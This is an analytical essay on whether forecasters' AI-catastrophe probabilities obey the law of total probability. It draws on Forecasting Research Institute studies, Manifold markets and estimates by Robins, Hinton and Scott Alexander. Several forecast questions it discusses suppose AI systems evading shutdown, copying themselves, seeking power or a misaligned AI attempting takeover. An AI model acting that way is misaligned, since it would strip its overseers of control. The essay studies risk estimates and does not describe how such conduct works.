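The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people forecast, has designed studies around conditional estimates. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were skeptics, including nine superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists concerned about the risk. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the study, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

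Over eight weeks, the participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of catastrophe. Most of these will have an answer by 2030. A crux and its negation form a partition, so a full check requires four figures: the headline figure P, the probability w of the crux, the risk p if the crux happens, and the risk q if it doesn't. The participants forecast 37 cruxes, spending about ten minutes on each of 33 and about an hour on each of the other four. The researchers judged from the participants' written reasoning that most were estimating the risk they would assign if they learned that the crux had happened, which is the conditional probability used in the law of total probability.

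But the researchers asked for only P, w and p. They calculated q from these with the formula already given for a missing estimate, so each completed set obeys the law by construction. For example, a concerned participant with the alias Vincent gave a 35% chance that, by 2070, world output will in some year exceed its previous record by at least 15%. The study puts Vincent's risk at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it, and the weighted sum is 30.0%. Another participant, Stella, gave such growth a 52% chance, and the risks are 1% with it and 19.8% without it, for a total of 10.0%. The totals are round because the researchers calculated the last figure in each set from the headline figure, so they are not evidence that the participants' own estimates were coherent.

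Vincent and Stella have a real disagreement about what explosive growth would indicate. Vincent takes it as a sign that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella points out that the question excludes output from AI outside human control, so a positive answer would mean people had learned to control very capable systems.

Three figures can still be incoherent if they imply a fourth below 0% or above 100%. The researchers asked participants to revise such sets. They dropped six of the 647 sets because the figures were still incoherent after revision or the participant declined to change them. They dropped seven more because the implied figure was exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible but seemed like a mistake. These 13 exclusions are 2% of the total. This percentage does not measure how often people made errors, because it omits every set that a participant corrected when asked.

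Rosenberg and colleagues add that random guesses would sometimes form a coherent set. How often depends on the headline figure. Suppose someone picks the probability of the crux and the risk given the crux at random, each between 0% and 100%. The set passes about 56% of the time if the headline figure is 25%, but less than 1% of the time if it is 0.1%. Real forecasters don't guess at random, but the low failure rate is clearly better evidence of coherence for the skeptics than for the concerned group. If a concerned participant thinks a crux is less likely than catastrophe, their headline figure cannot fall below the floor.

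The limit can be tight for a skeptic. Gus, whose headline figure was 0.5%, would have raised it to 5% if safety evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown by the end of 2030. He could therefore give that finding at most a 10% chance, and he gave it 3.5%. Ume, a concerned participant, would have dropped from 60% to 3% on the same finding, reasoning that only an aligned system would reveal such abilities. Ume gave the finding a 6% chance, so Ume's estimate without it must be 63.6% for the two to average to 60%. The rise is small despite the large drop because Ume thought the finding was unlikely.

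### Why value-of-information scores need coherent figures

To rank the cruxes, the researchers scored how much each forecaster could expect to learn from the answer. The score starts from a measure of how far a new probability x is from an old one y, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they separate. The value of information is the average divergence from the headline figure, weighted by how likely each answer is:

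VOI = w KL(p, P) + (1 − w) KL(q, P)

The researchers then divide this by the score of a perfect question, one that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. In their example, a forecaster named Alice puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a crux happening at 35%. She puts the risk at 28% if the crux happens and 15.7% if it doesn't. The crux scores 2.08% of the maximum, about as much as some of the better questions for the concerned group.

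Now suppose Alice had kept her 20% but put the risk at 30% whether or not the crux happened. The answer would make no difference to her estimate, so the question is worthless. Yet the formula gives it 5.6% of the maximum, well above the useful crux. Writing S for the weighted sum, wp + (1 − w)q, we can see where the extra comes from:

VOI = [w KL(p, S) + (1 − w) KL(q, S)] + KL(S, P)

The part in brackets is what she actually learns from the answer to the crux. The last term depends only on the gap between her weighted sum and her headline figure, and is zero when they are equal. So a forecaster whose figures break the law of total probability seems to expect to learn something from the answer when the only thing to learn is that the figures are inconsistent.

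The error could easily change a ranking. For the median concerned participant, the best question in the study scored 5.3% of the maximum, slightly less than Alice's worthless question. Calculating the fourth figure from the law removes the last term, which is a good reason to do it, but the method can't reveal a mistaken headline figure. If Alice's considered view were that the risk is 30% with or without the crux, she might still report only a headline risk of 20%, a 35% probability of the crux and a 30% risk with it. The formula would then give a risk of 14.6% without the crux, and her figures would pass the check even though the 20% wasn't her considered view.

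### Conditional trees

Readers also can't combine the cruxes into one larger partition, because the separate probabilities of two cruxes don't determine how likely both are to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the same study, acknowledges that the cruxes are probably correlated and that nobody asked how strongly.

A second project dealt with this, though only for a few questions. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and then named events that would change the estimate. According to the interview guide, interviewers should not accept a conditional answer as the headline figure, such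 as that catastrophe is very likely "if we do nothing from this point on".

The interviewers usually recorded the risk given each event but not the probability of the event itself, P(c), so the interviews allow only a partial check. The researchers write, "In retrospect, we also should have asked for P(c)!" As with Ord's estimates, an event that would multiply the risk by r can have a probability of at most 1/r. The average multiplier was 1.89, so an event with that effect can be at most 53% likely.

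The team wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight skeptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of the 13 kept after the first round. Eleven concerned experts each answered a few of the 13. The survey software compared each respondent's headline figure with the product wp and asked for a revision if the product was too large. The researchers followed up on any set of answers that was still incoherent at the end. The published answers are coherent because the survey required it, so they are not evidence of how coherent people's estimates are without such checks.

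One superforecaster's answers were coherent but surprising. This person gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, moving about freely or using their money. If that happened, the forecaster would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The product of 0.5% and 10% is 0.05%, so this scenario accounts for half of the extinction risk the forecaster sees. A probability above 1% for the scenario would have made the figures incoherent, because the product would have exceeded the overall 0.1%. This one answer scored 25% of the maximum and put the question at the top of the superforecasters' list for 2030.

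The fullest set of figures came from a follow-up in early 2024. The researchers took four high-scoring questions:

- whether AI systems would restrict people's lives in the way just described;
- whether experts would judge pathogens capable of causing extinction to be feasible soon and at low cost;
- whether AI would kill more than a million people without the world responding effectively;
- whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI system because it had sought power.

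Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and exactly one must come true. Seven superforecasters gave each combination a probability and estimated the risk of extinction if it came true. The researchers made sure that each person's probabilities for the combinations added up to 100% and showed each person the headline figure their answers implied.

This is the full calculation, with 16 scenarios in place of Lifland's five. It also comes close to being a test, because all seven forecasters had stated headline figures the year before. Five kept theirs, one went from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another went from 1% to 4.2%. Working through the combinations may have shown these two that their old figures were too low for what they believed about the scenarios. But more than half a year had passed, and McCaslin and colleagues say that events in between may have changed the forecasters'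 minds. The five unchanged figures are weak evidence too, because the form displayed the earlier answers beside the empty cells, and the forecasters could have chosen estimates that reproduced them.

Researchers could easily design a proper test. They would ask forecasters for all four figures separately, in random order and without showing them the earlier answers, and do the multiplication only afterward. They could then tell forecasters about any gap and let them decide which figure to change.

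### Conditional questions on forecasting platforms

The figures on forecasting platforms come from whoever chooses to take part. A version of Lifland's poll appeared on Metaculus within a month of the original. McCaslin and colleagues posted their extinction question and four of their cruxes on Metaculus and on Manifold, where people bet with play money. On Manifold they also posted conditional pairs, each with one question about extinction if a crux happens and another if it doesn't.

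If the prices of such a set break the law of total probability, a trader can profit. Suppose catastrophe trades at 12% and the crux at 30%, while the conditional questions trade at 20% if the crux happens and 5% if it doesn't. The weighted sum is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 9.5%, so the catastrophe ticket is 2.5 points too expensive. The trader can run the earlier Dutch book in reverse, paying 0.88 for a ticket against catastrophe, 0.20 and 0.05 for the two conditional bets, and 0.045 for a ticket that pays 0.15 if the crux happens. The trader spends 1.175 and gets back 1.20 in every case, for a sure gain of 0.025. These purchases push the catastrophe price down and the conditional prices up, so the gap would soon close in a busy market.

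A breach may well stay open on a question about extinction by 2100. The sure gain is 2.1% of the money tied up, and the trader may have to wait more than 70 years for it. A deposit at 3% interest would earn as much in under nine months. The trader might get out sooner, because once the crux is settled, the conditional question that still applies is equivalent to the headline question, and the two should have the same price. But even if that took only four years, the gain would be about half a percent a year. The gain also disappears if the trader's own orders move the four prices by a total of about 2.5 points, which doesn't take much money when few people are trading. McCaslin and colleagues suspected that their questions were too technical to draw many forecasters. Metaculus combines people's forecasts and doesn't take bets, so someone who notices a breach there can only change their own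 forecast.

The market questions also have to match the original cruxes. One crux was that AI kills more than a million people and the world's response is ineffectual. The Manifold question is whether the response will be inadequate *if* AI kills that many. Its price is therefore a conditional estimate, and using it as the scenario weight would make the scenario look far more likely than it is. The correct weight is that price multiplied by the probability that AI kills more than a million people, which needs a separate market.

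Prices that satisfy the law of total probability may still be poor evidence of what traders believe. Nobody can spend their winnings after extinction, so traders have reason to bet against it in every market, whatever they think the risk is. If they drove the headline price and both conditional prices down to nearly zero, the weighted sum of the conditional prices would closely match the headline price.

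## Is a headline figure outside every conditional estimate always a mistake?

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% if there is a coordinated slowdown, 40% if there is not, and 50% overall. The headline figure fails the range test because no weighted average of 5% and 40% can equal 50%. Solving for the implied probability of a slowdown gives −29%.

An opponent could exploit these figures without knowing how likely the person thinks a slowdown is. The opponent sells them a catastrophe ticket for 0.50 and buys both called-off bets from them, for 0.05 and 0.40. As before, the payouts cancel if catastrophe occurs, so the opponent gains 0.45 if there is a slowdown and 0.10 if there is not. The earlier Dutch book needed a fourth trade, priced at the person's probability of a slowdown, but this one needs only three trades.

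The person can make their estimates coherent by lowering the headline figure or raising the 40%. If they kept the headline figure and gave a slowdown a 20% chance, the risk without one would have to be 61%. If they gave a slowdown a 50% chance, it would have to be 95%.

This check assumes that the three figures are answers to the same question. The questions can differ in several ways that put the headline figure outside the range of the conditional estimates without any error.

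### How the mistake happens

One likely cause of such a headline figure is that a person asked for an overall probability pictures a vivid worst case, such as an all-out race between AI companies, and reports the risk in that case. A race is only one of the possible futures without a slowdown, and the milder ones could well bring the average risk across all of them down to 40%. The 50% is then a conditional estimate that the person has mistaken for a headline figure. The interview guide for the *Conditional Trees* study warned interviewers about a similar substitution.

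Asking the person what they had in mind, and how likely they think it is, would settle the matter. Suppose they give a slowdown a 30% chance, a race 40% and everything else 30%. If they put the risk at 40% on average without a slowdown and 50% in a race, it must be about 27% in everything else. With a 5% risk in a slowdown, the headline figure comes to 29.5%, well below 50%.

People may also answer the questions on different occasions. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models on human feedback, has said that his estimates vary from day to day. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Someone whose views vary that much could give conditional estimates of 25% and 45% on a 33% day and a headline figure on a 66% day. The headline figure would then be higher than both conditional estimates, even if the person's figures were coherent on each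 day. Asking for all the estimates again in one sitting would show whether they still conflict.

### A scenario left off the list

Someone might put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 30% if AGI arrives before 2040, 20% if it arrives later, and 12% overall. The headline figure is below both conditional estimates, but it may not be a mistake, because those estimates leave out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive by 2100.

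Let n be the probability of no AGI by 2100, and suppose the risk is then zero. If a is the average risk across the futures with AGI, the law says:

0.12 = (1 − n) × a

Since a must be between 20% and 30%, n must be between 40% and 60%. If n is 50%, for example, the person could give AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 30% chance of arriving later. The total risk is then 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.12, which matches the headline figure. If less capable AI could also cause a catastrophe, the probability of no AGI would have to be higher. With a 5% risk of catastrophe without AGI, n would have to be between 53% and 72%.

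The excuse works only if the person holds a specific view about timelines, which a reader can check. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2100, and sees no risk without it, must have a headline figure between 17% and 25.5%, so 12% is a mistake. It is also a mistake if "later" in the question included "never", as it has to in the last period of Lifland's poll, because the conditional estimates then cover every case.

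A missing scenario can explain a headline figure below every conditional estimate only if it is safer than all the listed scenarios, and a figure above them only if it is more dangerous than all of them, which is usually harder to believe. Suppose the person who said 50% had given 5% for a binding treaty and 40% for an unrestrained race. The list omits the half-measures in between, but these could explain the 50% only if they were more dangerous than the race. Even if half-measures were certain to end in catastrophe, they would need at least a 17% chance of happening to raise the overall figure to 50%. If the listed scenarios are "a slowdown" and "no slowdown", no scenario can be missing, because those two cover every possibility.

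### Different periods

People also attach different time limits to their figures, or none. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The time limits also vary among the older estimates collected in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*.

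| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of AI that makes human labor obsolete |
| Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 |
| Emad Mostaque, 2024 | 50% | AI wipes out humanity | Undefined |

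Suppose someone gives a headline figure of 20% for catastrophe by 2100, and conditional estimates with no end date of 30% with a slowdown and 50% without one. Their overall probability with no end date must be between 30% and 50%, so the figures are consistent if they place 10 to 30 percentage points of risk after 2100.

For that to hold, at least a third of the person's total risk would have to come after 2100. This is reasonable if they expect AGI in the 2090s, but odd if they expect it by 2035 and think, as Christiano does about AI takeover, that nearly all the danger falls within ten years of building powerful AI.

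A difference in time periods can excuse a headline figure above every conditional estimate only if the headline covers the longer period. A headline figure for catastrophe by 2100 cannot be higher than every undated conditional estimate, because a longer period can only add risk. The person who said 50% could use the excuse if 5% and 40% were estimates for catastrophe by 2050 and 50% had no end date. Their figures would then imply at least 10 percentage points of risk after 2050. If instead the 50% were for catastrophe by 2050 and the conditional estimates had no end date, the mismatch would make the inconsistency worse.

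When an estimate covers a period that starts with an event, as Christiano's does, comparing it with an estimate for a fixed date also requires the probability that the event happens in time. Suppose someone accepts the 20% on the assumption that powerful AI gets built, and thinks there is an 80% chance it will be built by 2090. If the risk is the same whenever it arrives, their probability that most humans die by 2100 must be at least 80% of 20%, or 16%. They could therefore say 16% by 2100 and 20% within ten years of powerful AI without contradicting themselves.

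A headline figure can also fall outside the range because it concerns a different outcome from the conditional estimates, or because those estimates suppose that someone imposes the scenario from outside.

### Deferring to other people

Some people work out a probability from their own reasoning and then adjust it because others disagree. If they adjust the headline figure but not the conditional estimates, the two will no longer be consistent.

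In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira questions Liam Robins, a mathematics student who had done this in a 2025 essay. Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, has listed eleven claims that someone might make to reject the case for doom. Robins's estimates included a 15% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040, a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness, and a 20% chance that people would stop a misaligned AI in time. He merged two of the claims and set aside another as irrelevant. The rest gave a total of 37.5%.

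Robins then multiplied the total by three factors:

- 0.75, because past predictions of doom have failed;
- 0.2, because superforecasters think the risk is very low;
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried.

Together they cut the figure by 91%, to 3.38%. In an earlier version of the essay, the total was 30.6% and the final figure was 2.76%. Between the two versions, Robins read an Anthropic study of misbehaving AI models and lowered the estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%.

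Robins called the multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds, not the probability. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.60 to 1. Multiplying by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, or 5.1%, so the cut was too large even if the multipliers were right. But this error matters less than what happened to the other figures.

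The claims divide the future into three cases. In the first, AI doesn't get far beyond human intelligence by 2040, and Robins sees no risk. In the second, AI does get that far but isn't a threat in itself, so the only risk is from what people do with it. In the third, a misaligned AI sets out to take over. Robins puts the risk at 20% in the second case and 79% in the third. Robins also gives superintelligence an 84% chance, so a headline figure of 3.38% means a risk of only 4% if superintelligence arrives, which is below both the 20% and the 79%.

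In the debate, Robins explained that 38% was the number he would have reached "in a room by myself". This removes the contradiction, provided he gave the claim-by-claim figures on the same basis. Those figures add up to 37.5%, which is consistent with 38% but not with 3.38%. He would need a separate, lower set of claim-by-claim figures to match 3.38%.

Robins can take account of superforecasters' opinions without knowing which of his claims is wrong, even though those opinions are evidence only about the total probability of catastrophe. If their low estimates are equally strong evidence against catastrophe in every kind of future, he can multiply the probability of each catastrophic ending by 0.09, leave the probabilities of the safe endings unchanged, and then rescale them all to add up to 100%.

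| Kind of future | Probability before | Risk before | Probability after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence by 2040 | 16% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Superintelligence that is no threat in itself | 49% | 20% | 61% | 2% |
| Misaligned superintelligence that tries to take over | 35% | 79% | 15% | 26% |
| Overall risk | | 37.5% | | 5.1% |

Both the weights and the conditional estimates change. Futures without superintelligence become more likely because they always end safely. Other adjustments would also be coherent, but some would have to be surprising. Even if Robins became sure that people would stop every misaligned AI, the 20% risk in the second row would still contribute 9.8 percentage points, nearly three times his headline figure. To keep the 3.38% figure, he would have to be much more confident that people with an aligned superintelligence would live in peace.

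Robins doesn't seem to have carried the adjustment through. By the end of the debate he had weakened the three factors, which raised the calculated figure to 8%, but his gut feeling was still about 5%. He again mentioned a 15% chance of no AGI when explaining why he expected things to turn out fine. Combined with a 5% headline figure, that chance implies a risk of about 6% if AGI does arrive, whereas his figures for the separate claims imply 44%.

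He also wondered why superforecasters were so optimistic. He said he would trust them less if a third of them expected no AGI soon, a third expected alignment by default and a third expected technical work to solve the problem. He would also learn from their answers which of his own figures to change.

A year later, Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, called the earlier adjustment a mistake. His own reasoning now gave 42.22%. He dropped the factors for failed predictions and unworried insiders, and averaged his figure with a superforecaster median of 0.88%, giving the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

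0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Most of the rise came from deferring less. With the old factors, 42.22% would have become only 3.8%. The 0.88% is also a median for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is not quite the outcome Robins had in mind. The new headline figure still needs its own conditional estimates, because those behind the 42.22% cannot produce 17.42%.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has also given two figures. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him saying in 2024 that he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%. He added that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower, and that 10% to 20% takes their opinions into account. He still uses the lower range. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the Guardian, gives that range as his probability that AI causes human extinction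 within the next few decades.

If Hinton gave conditional estimates based on his personal view, at least one would have to be above 50%, and all of them could easily be above 20%. His 10% to 20% figure would then seem to fail the check, but the only mistake would be comparing it with those estimates. Hinton also told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and that the number was meant to convey a serious risk. He said nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. A figure chosen to make that point may not be precise enough for the check.

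Deference lowers the headline figure for both Robins and Hinton. It could excuse the person who said 5%, 40% and 50% only if they were deferring to people more pessimistic than themselves. In every such case, the person should be asked for their conditional estimates after making the same allowance for other people's opinions. If those estimates don't change, the headline figure is inconsistent with them.

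### Infinitely many scenarios

The range test has one exception, which requires infinitely many scenarios. Someone might believe that dangerous AI will arrive in some future year and a reliable defense against it in another, with no limit on how far off either may be, and that catastrophe follows if the danger comes first. If they also think no year is more likely than any other for either arrival, they must give every year a probability of zero, because any larger probability, added up over enough years, would exceed 100%.

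Suppose this person learns that the danger will arrive in year 500. The defense will be in time only if it arrives in one of the first 500 years, and those years together have zero probability compared with the infinitely many that follow. The person's estimate of catastrophe, given that the danger arrives in year 500, is therefore 100%. The same reasoning applies to every other year, however late, so all the conditional estimates on this list are 100%.

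Suppose instead they learn that the defense will arrive in year 500. A catastrophe would then require the danger to come in one of the 499 years before it, which has probability zero, and the same is true for any other year. One list of conditional estimates therefore requires a headline figure of 100% and the other requires 0%, so no figure satisfies both. A headline figure of 50% is outside both ranges.

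Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, give this example in terms of two whole numbers and attribute it to Lévy. They credit de Finetti with first noticing, about fifty years earlier, that probabilities could behave this way.

The proof of the range test requires the weights to add up to 1, but here every weight is zero, so they add up to zero. Most mathematicians rule this out by assuming countable additivity, which means that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive outcomes equals the sum of their separate probabilities. De Finetti did not assume it, and his betting argument establishes only finite additivity, the same rule for finite lists. His argument allows only finitely many bets. With infinitely many, an opponent could win for certain from the person who says 50%, by buying a catastrophe ticket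 for 0.50 and selling a called-off bet at a price of 1 for every possible year of danger.

Schervish and colleagues also worked out how far outside the range a headline figure can be. Any finitely additive probability is a mixture of a countably additive part and a part that is purely finitely additive, like the even spread over all future years. Let β be the share of the second part. Suppose the headline figure is higher than every conditional estimate by at least g. Multiplying each estimate by its weight and adding up gives:

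Σ P(D and s) ≤ (P(D) − g) Σ P(s) ≤ P(D) − g

The separate scenarios therefore leave at least g of the full probability of catastrophe unaccounted for. At most β can be unaccounted for in this way, so g cannot be larger than β. The same limit applies to a headline figure that is too low. If β is 10%, the headline figure can be at most 10 percentage points outside the range, and if β is zero, it must fall within the range.

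Schervish and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the gap can come as close to this limit as one likes for some event and some list. In many cases every scenario on the list has a probability above zero, so the exception doesn't depend on conditioning on something with zero probability. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) extends the result to lists too long to number one by one, such as a list of every exact moment at which AGI might arrive. With such lists, even a countably additive probability can fall outside the range of its conditional estimates, if those estimates follow de Finetti's theory of conditional probability.

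A person who has given figures for a slowdown and for no slowdown has still made a mistake if their headline figure is outside both. The proof holds for any finite list of scenarios, because the weights add up to 1. It also holds for an infinite list whose weights add up to 1. For example, someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving next year, and in each later year a 10% chance if it hasn't arrived already. The yearly probabilities are then 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on without end, and they add up to 100%.

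## Should a likely slowdown lower the headline figure?

When someone comes to think that governments will probably slow AI down, one of their scenario weights changes, so their headline figure ought to fall. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, considered this argument in *My AI Opinions* (2026) but kept his probability of catastrophe at 20%, the figure he gave before he thought a pause was realistic. He now gives about a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

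He says a likely slowdown seems to call for a lower figure, perhaps 12%, but he gives three reasons for staying at 20%. He argues that pauses are more likely in worlds that would have been safer anyway, that a pause mostly delays the danger, and that rounding removes the small difference that remains.

Alexander's "good pause" is closer to a slowdown. Each country monitors the other's data centers, and both limit training to an agreed rate that leaves time to test each generation of AI. The agreement has to satisfy both countries and most of the AI safety community, so "no pause" includes botched pauses as well as races. The catastrophe is probably AI wiping out humanity, since Alexander calls dictatorship "sub-existential" and counts nuclear war and bioweapons separately.

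### Where the 12% comes from

Alexander doesn't show the calculation, but 12% is 60% of 20%:

0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 0% = 12%

This calculation treats 20% as the risk without a pause and assumes a pause would remove all of it, which is a lot to expect of any agreement. If the risk with a pause is r, the headline figure is 12% + 0.40r.

| Risk with a pause | Headline figure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 5% | 14% |
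| 10% | 16% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% |

A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% without a pause can give a headline figure of exactly 20% only if they also put the risk at 20% with a pause.

Alexander's unrounded figures are different. He thinks the risk without a pause is probably a few points above 20%, and the overall risk, which allows for the chance of a pause, a few points below. He rounds both to 20% because people get annoyed by figures as precise as 18%. If the two figures are 23% and 18%, the risk with a pause must be:

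(18% − 0.60 × 23%) / 0.40 = 10.5%

That is less than half the risk without a slowdown, which would be hard to guess from two published figures of 20%. But "a few points" is vague, and the result depends heavily on the number it stands for.

| Risk without a pause | Overall risk | Implied risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 19% | 16% |
| 22% | 19% | 14.5% |
| 23% | 18% | 10.5% |
| 24% | 17% | 6.5% |
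| 25% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 26% | 15% | impossible |

Rounded to the nearest ten, 23% and 18% both become 20%, but 12% becomes 10%. Rounding, the third reason, therefore works only if the other two have already kept the figure above 15%. If the risk without a pause is 23%, the risk with a pause must be more than 3% for that to happen. Alexander admits another possible explanation, that he has grown too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

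### Delay or prevention

Alexander thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, to "maybe centuries later", and that delay doesn't lower a probability of doom. Whether it does depends on the figure's end date. In the scenario he considers most likely, which assumes no pause, AI crosses the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s. A 30-year pause would move that to about 2070. Even if the pause only delayed the danger, it would then reduce the probability of catastrophe by 2060 as much as removing the risk altogether, and 12% would be roughly right. The same pause would barely reduce the probability of catastrophe by 2100, and would not reduce a probability with no end date.

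If the headline figure has no end date, a pause lowers it only by preventing catastrophe, not by postponing it. Suppose the risk is 20% without a pause, and a pause has a 40% chance of happening and would prevent a share c of that risk and postpone the rest. The headline figure is then 20% × (1 − 0.40c), which is 16% if a pause would prevent half the risk and 18% if it would prevent a quarter.

A month later, Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gave several reasons why a deal would last decades at most. The START treaties, which limited nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before expiring in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also hide a small share of its chips and use them to build a dangerous military AI, which might take somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a small group could train a dangerous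 system on a university department's hardware.

How much a pause prevents therefore depends on how people use the time. Under Plan A, AI systems about as capable as the top human geniuses spend roughly ten years on alignment and other problems. Alexander thinks that if people did nothing for fifty years, the agreement would probably fall apart and leave the world where it started. *My AI Opinions* also says a pause would give alignment research more time, and puts the difference between an excellent, well-resourced alignment team and a rushed, mediocre one at 20 percentage points. Those teams differ in skill and computing power as well as time, but the estimate is still hard to reconcile with a pause that prevents almost nothing.

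A long pause also leaves more time for other disasters. Over 30 years, Alexander gives bioweapons, nuclear weapons and a slow social decline a 5% chance each of destroying humanity. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 14.3%. That risk doesn't count toward a headline figure for AI alone, and would lower it slightly, because AI can't destroy humanity if something else already has.

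A headline figure for all causes must also include the other risks humanity would face during a pause. If the risk from AI is 10.5% once humanity gets through a 30-year pause, the total is 23.3%. That is about the same as the 23% risk from AI without a pause, although the 23% leaves out whatever other risks remain in that case. At the same yearly rates, a five-year pause would add only 2.5% of other risk. Alexander considers pauses that short an easy choice and thinks even a 30-year pause would probably be worth it.

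### Safer worlds may get more pauses

Alexander's first reason is that longer timelines and more warning shots make both pauses and successful alignment more likely. A warning shot is an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the first weeks of COVID did.

Suppose, as a simple model, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, that governments are more likely to agree to a pause if alignment is easy, and that a pause halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases.

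| Kind of world | Probability | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 60% | 5% | 10% |
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Among 1,000 such worlds, 400 have a pause. Of these, 300 are easy, with 15 catastrophes, and 100 are hard, with 20. Someone who learns that there will be a pause should therefore put the risk at 35 in 400, or 8.75%. The 600 worlds without a pause consist of 200 easy ones, with 20 catastrophes, and 400 hard ones, with 160. Someone who learns that there will be no pause should put the risk at 180 in 600, or 30%. There are 215 catastrophes in all, so the headline figure is 21.5%, and the law holds:

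0.40 × 8.75% + 0.60 × 30% = 21.5%

Comparing the two conditional estimates overstates how much a pause reduces the risk. The risk is more than two thirds lower in worlds with a pause, but a pause only halves the risk in any given world. The rest of the difference is a selection effect, because three quarters of the worlds with a pause are easy, compared with one third of the worlds without one.

If an outside power imposed a pause on all 1,000 worlds, there would be 25 catastrophes in the easy worlds and 100 in the hard ones, for a risk of 12.5%. If it made pauses impossible, there would be 50 and 200, for a risk of 25%. These are imposed-scenario estimates, which give the probability of catastrophe if someone brought the scenario about, not the probability after learning that it happened.

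The law of total probability doesn't apply to imposed-scenario estimates. Weighting them by the 40% chance of a pause gives 0.40 × 12.5% + 0.60 × 25% = 20%, which is 1.5 points too low. A reader who ran the check with these figures would find a discrepancy even though the person's beliefs are coherent.

The gap arises because pauses are more likely in the easy world, where they reduce risk less. A pause reduces risk by 5 points in an easy world and 20 in a hard one, or 12.5 on average. If pauses were equally likely in both, a 40% chance of one would reduce risk by 5 points. But the chance is 60% in the easy world and 20% in the hard one, so the actual reduction is half of 60% × 5 plus half of 20% × 20, which is 3.5 points. That lowers the figure from 25% to 21.5%, whereas the shortcut that took Alexander from 20% to 12% would have lowered it to 15%.

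So pauses must be likelier in safer worlds and also reduce risk by fewer percentage points there. If a pause cut risk by 5 percentage points in both kinds of world, the conditional estimates would be 12.5% with a pause and 30% without, the imposed-scenario estimates would be 20% and 25%, and both pairs would give a headline figure of 23%. A smaller reduction in safer worlds is plausible, since they have less risk to remove.

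A pause could also be more likely in worlds where alignment is hard. Alexander thinks a warning shot would probably come from an AI that was erratic, or that was hostile and acted too early. Such a disaster could lead to a pause, but it would also be evidence that alignment is hard. If we swap the chances in the model, so that a pause has a 20% chance in easy worlds and 60% in hard ones, the conditional estimates become 16.25% with a pause and 20% without, and the headline figure is 18.5%. The possibility of a pause now lowers the overall risk by 6.5 points, nearly twice as much as before, even though the conditional estimates make a pause look almost useless.

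### Do Alexander's three reasons fit together?

They can, if his old figure of 20% is an imposed-scenario estimate. He arrived at it when he didn't think a pause was realistic, so it is at least close to the risk if pauses were impossible. Take 23% as the risk on learning that there will be no pause, and 18% as the overall risk. Let x be the risk that the worlds with a pause would have had without it. Then:

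0.60 × 23% + 0.40 × x = 20%

This gives an x of 15.5%, and the pause lowers it to 10.5%. Selection therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 12.5 points between 23% and 10.5%, and the pause itself accounts for 5. A pause that prevents about a third of the risk and postpones the rest fits Alexander's view that the effect is mostly delay. On these figures, a 40% chance of a pause should lower his estimate by only two points.

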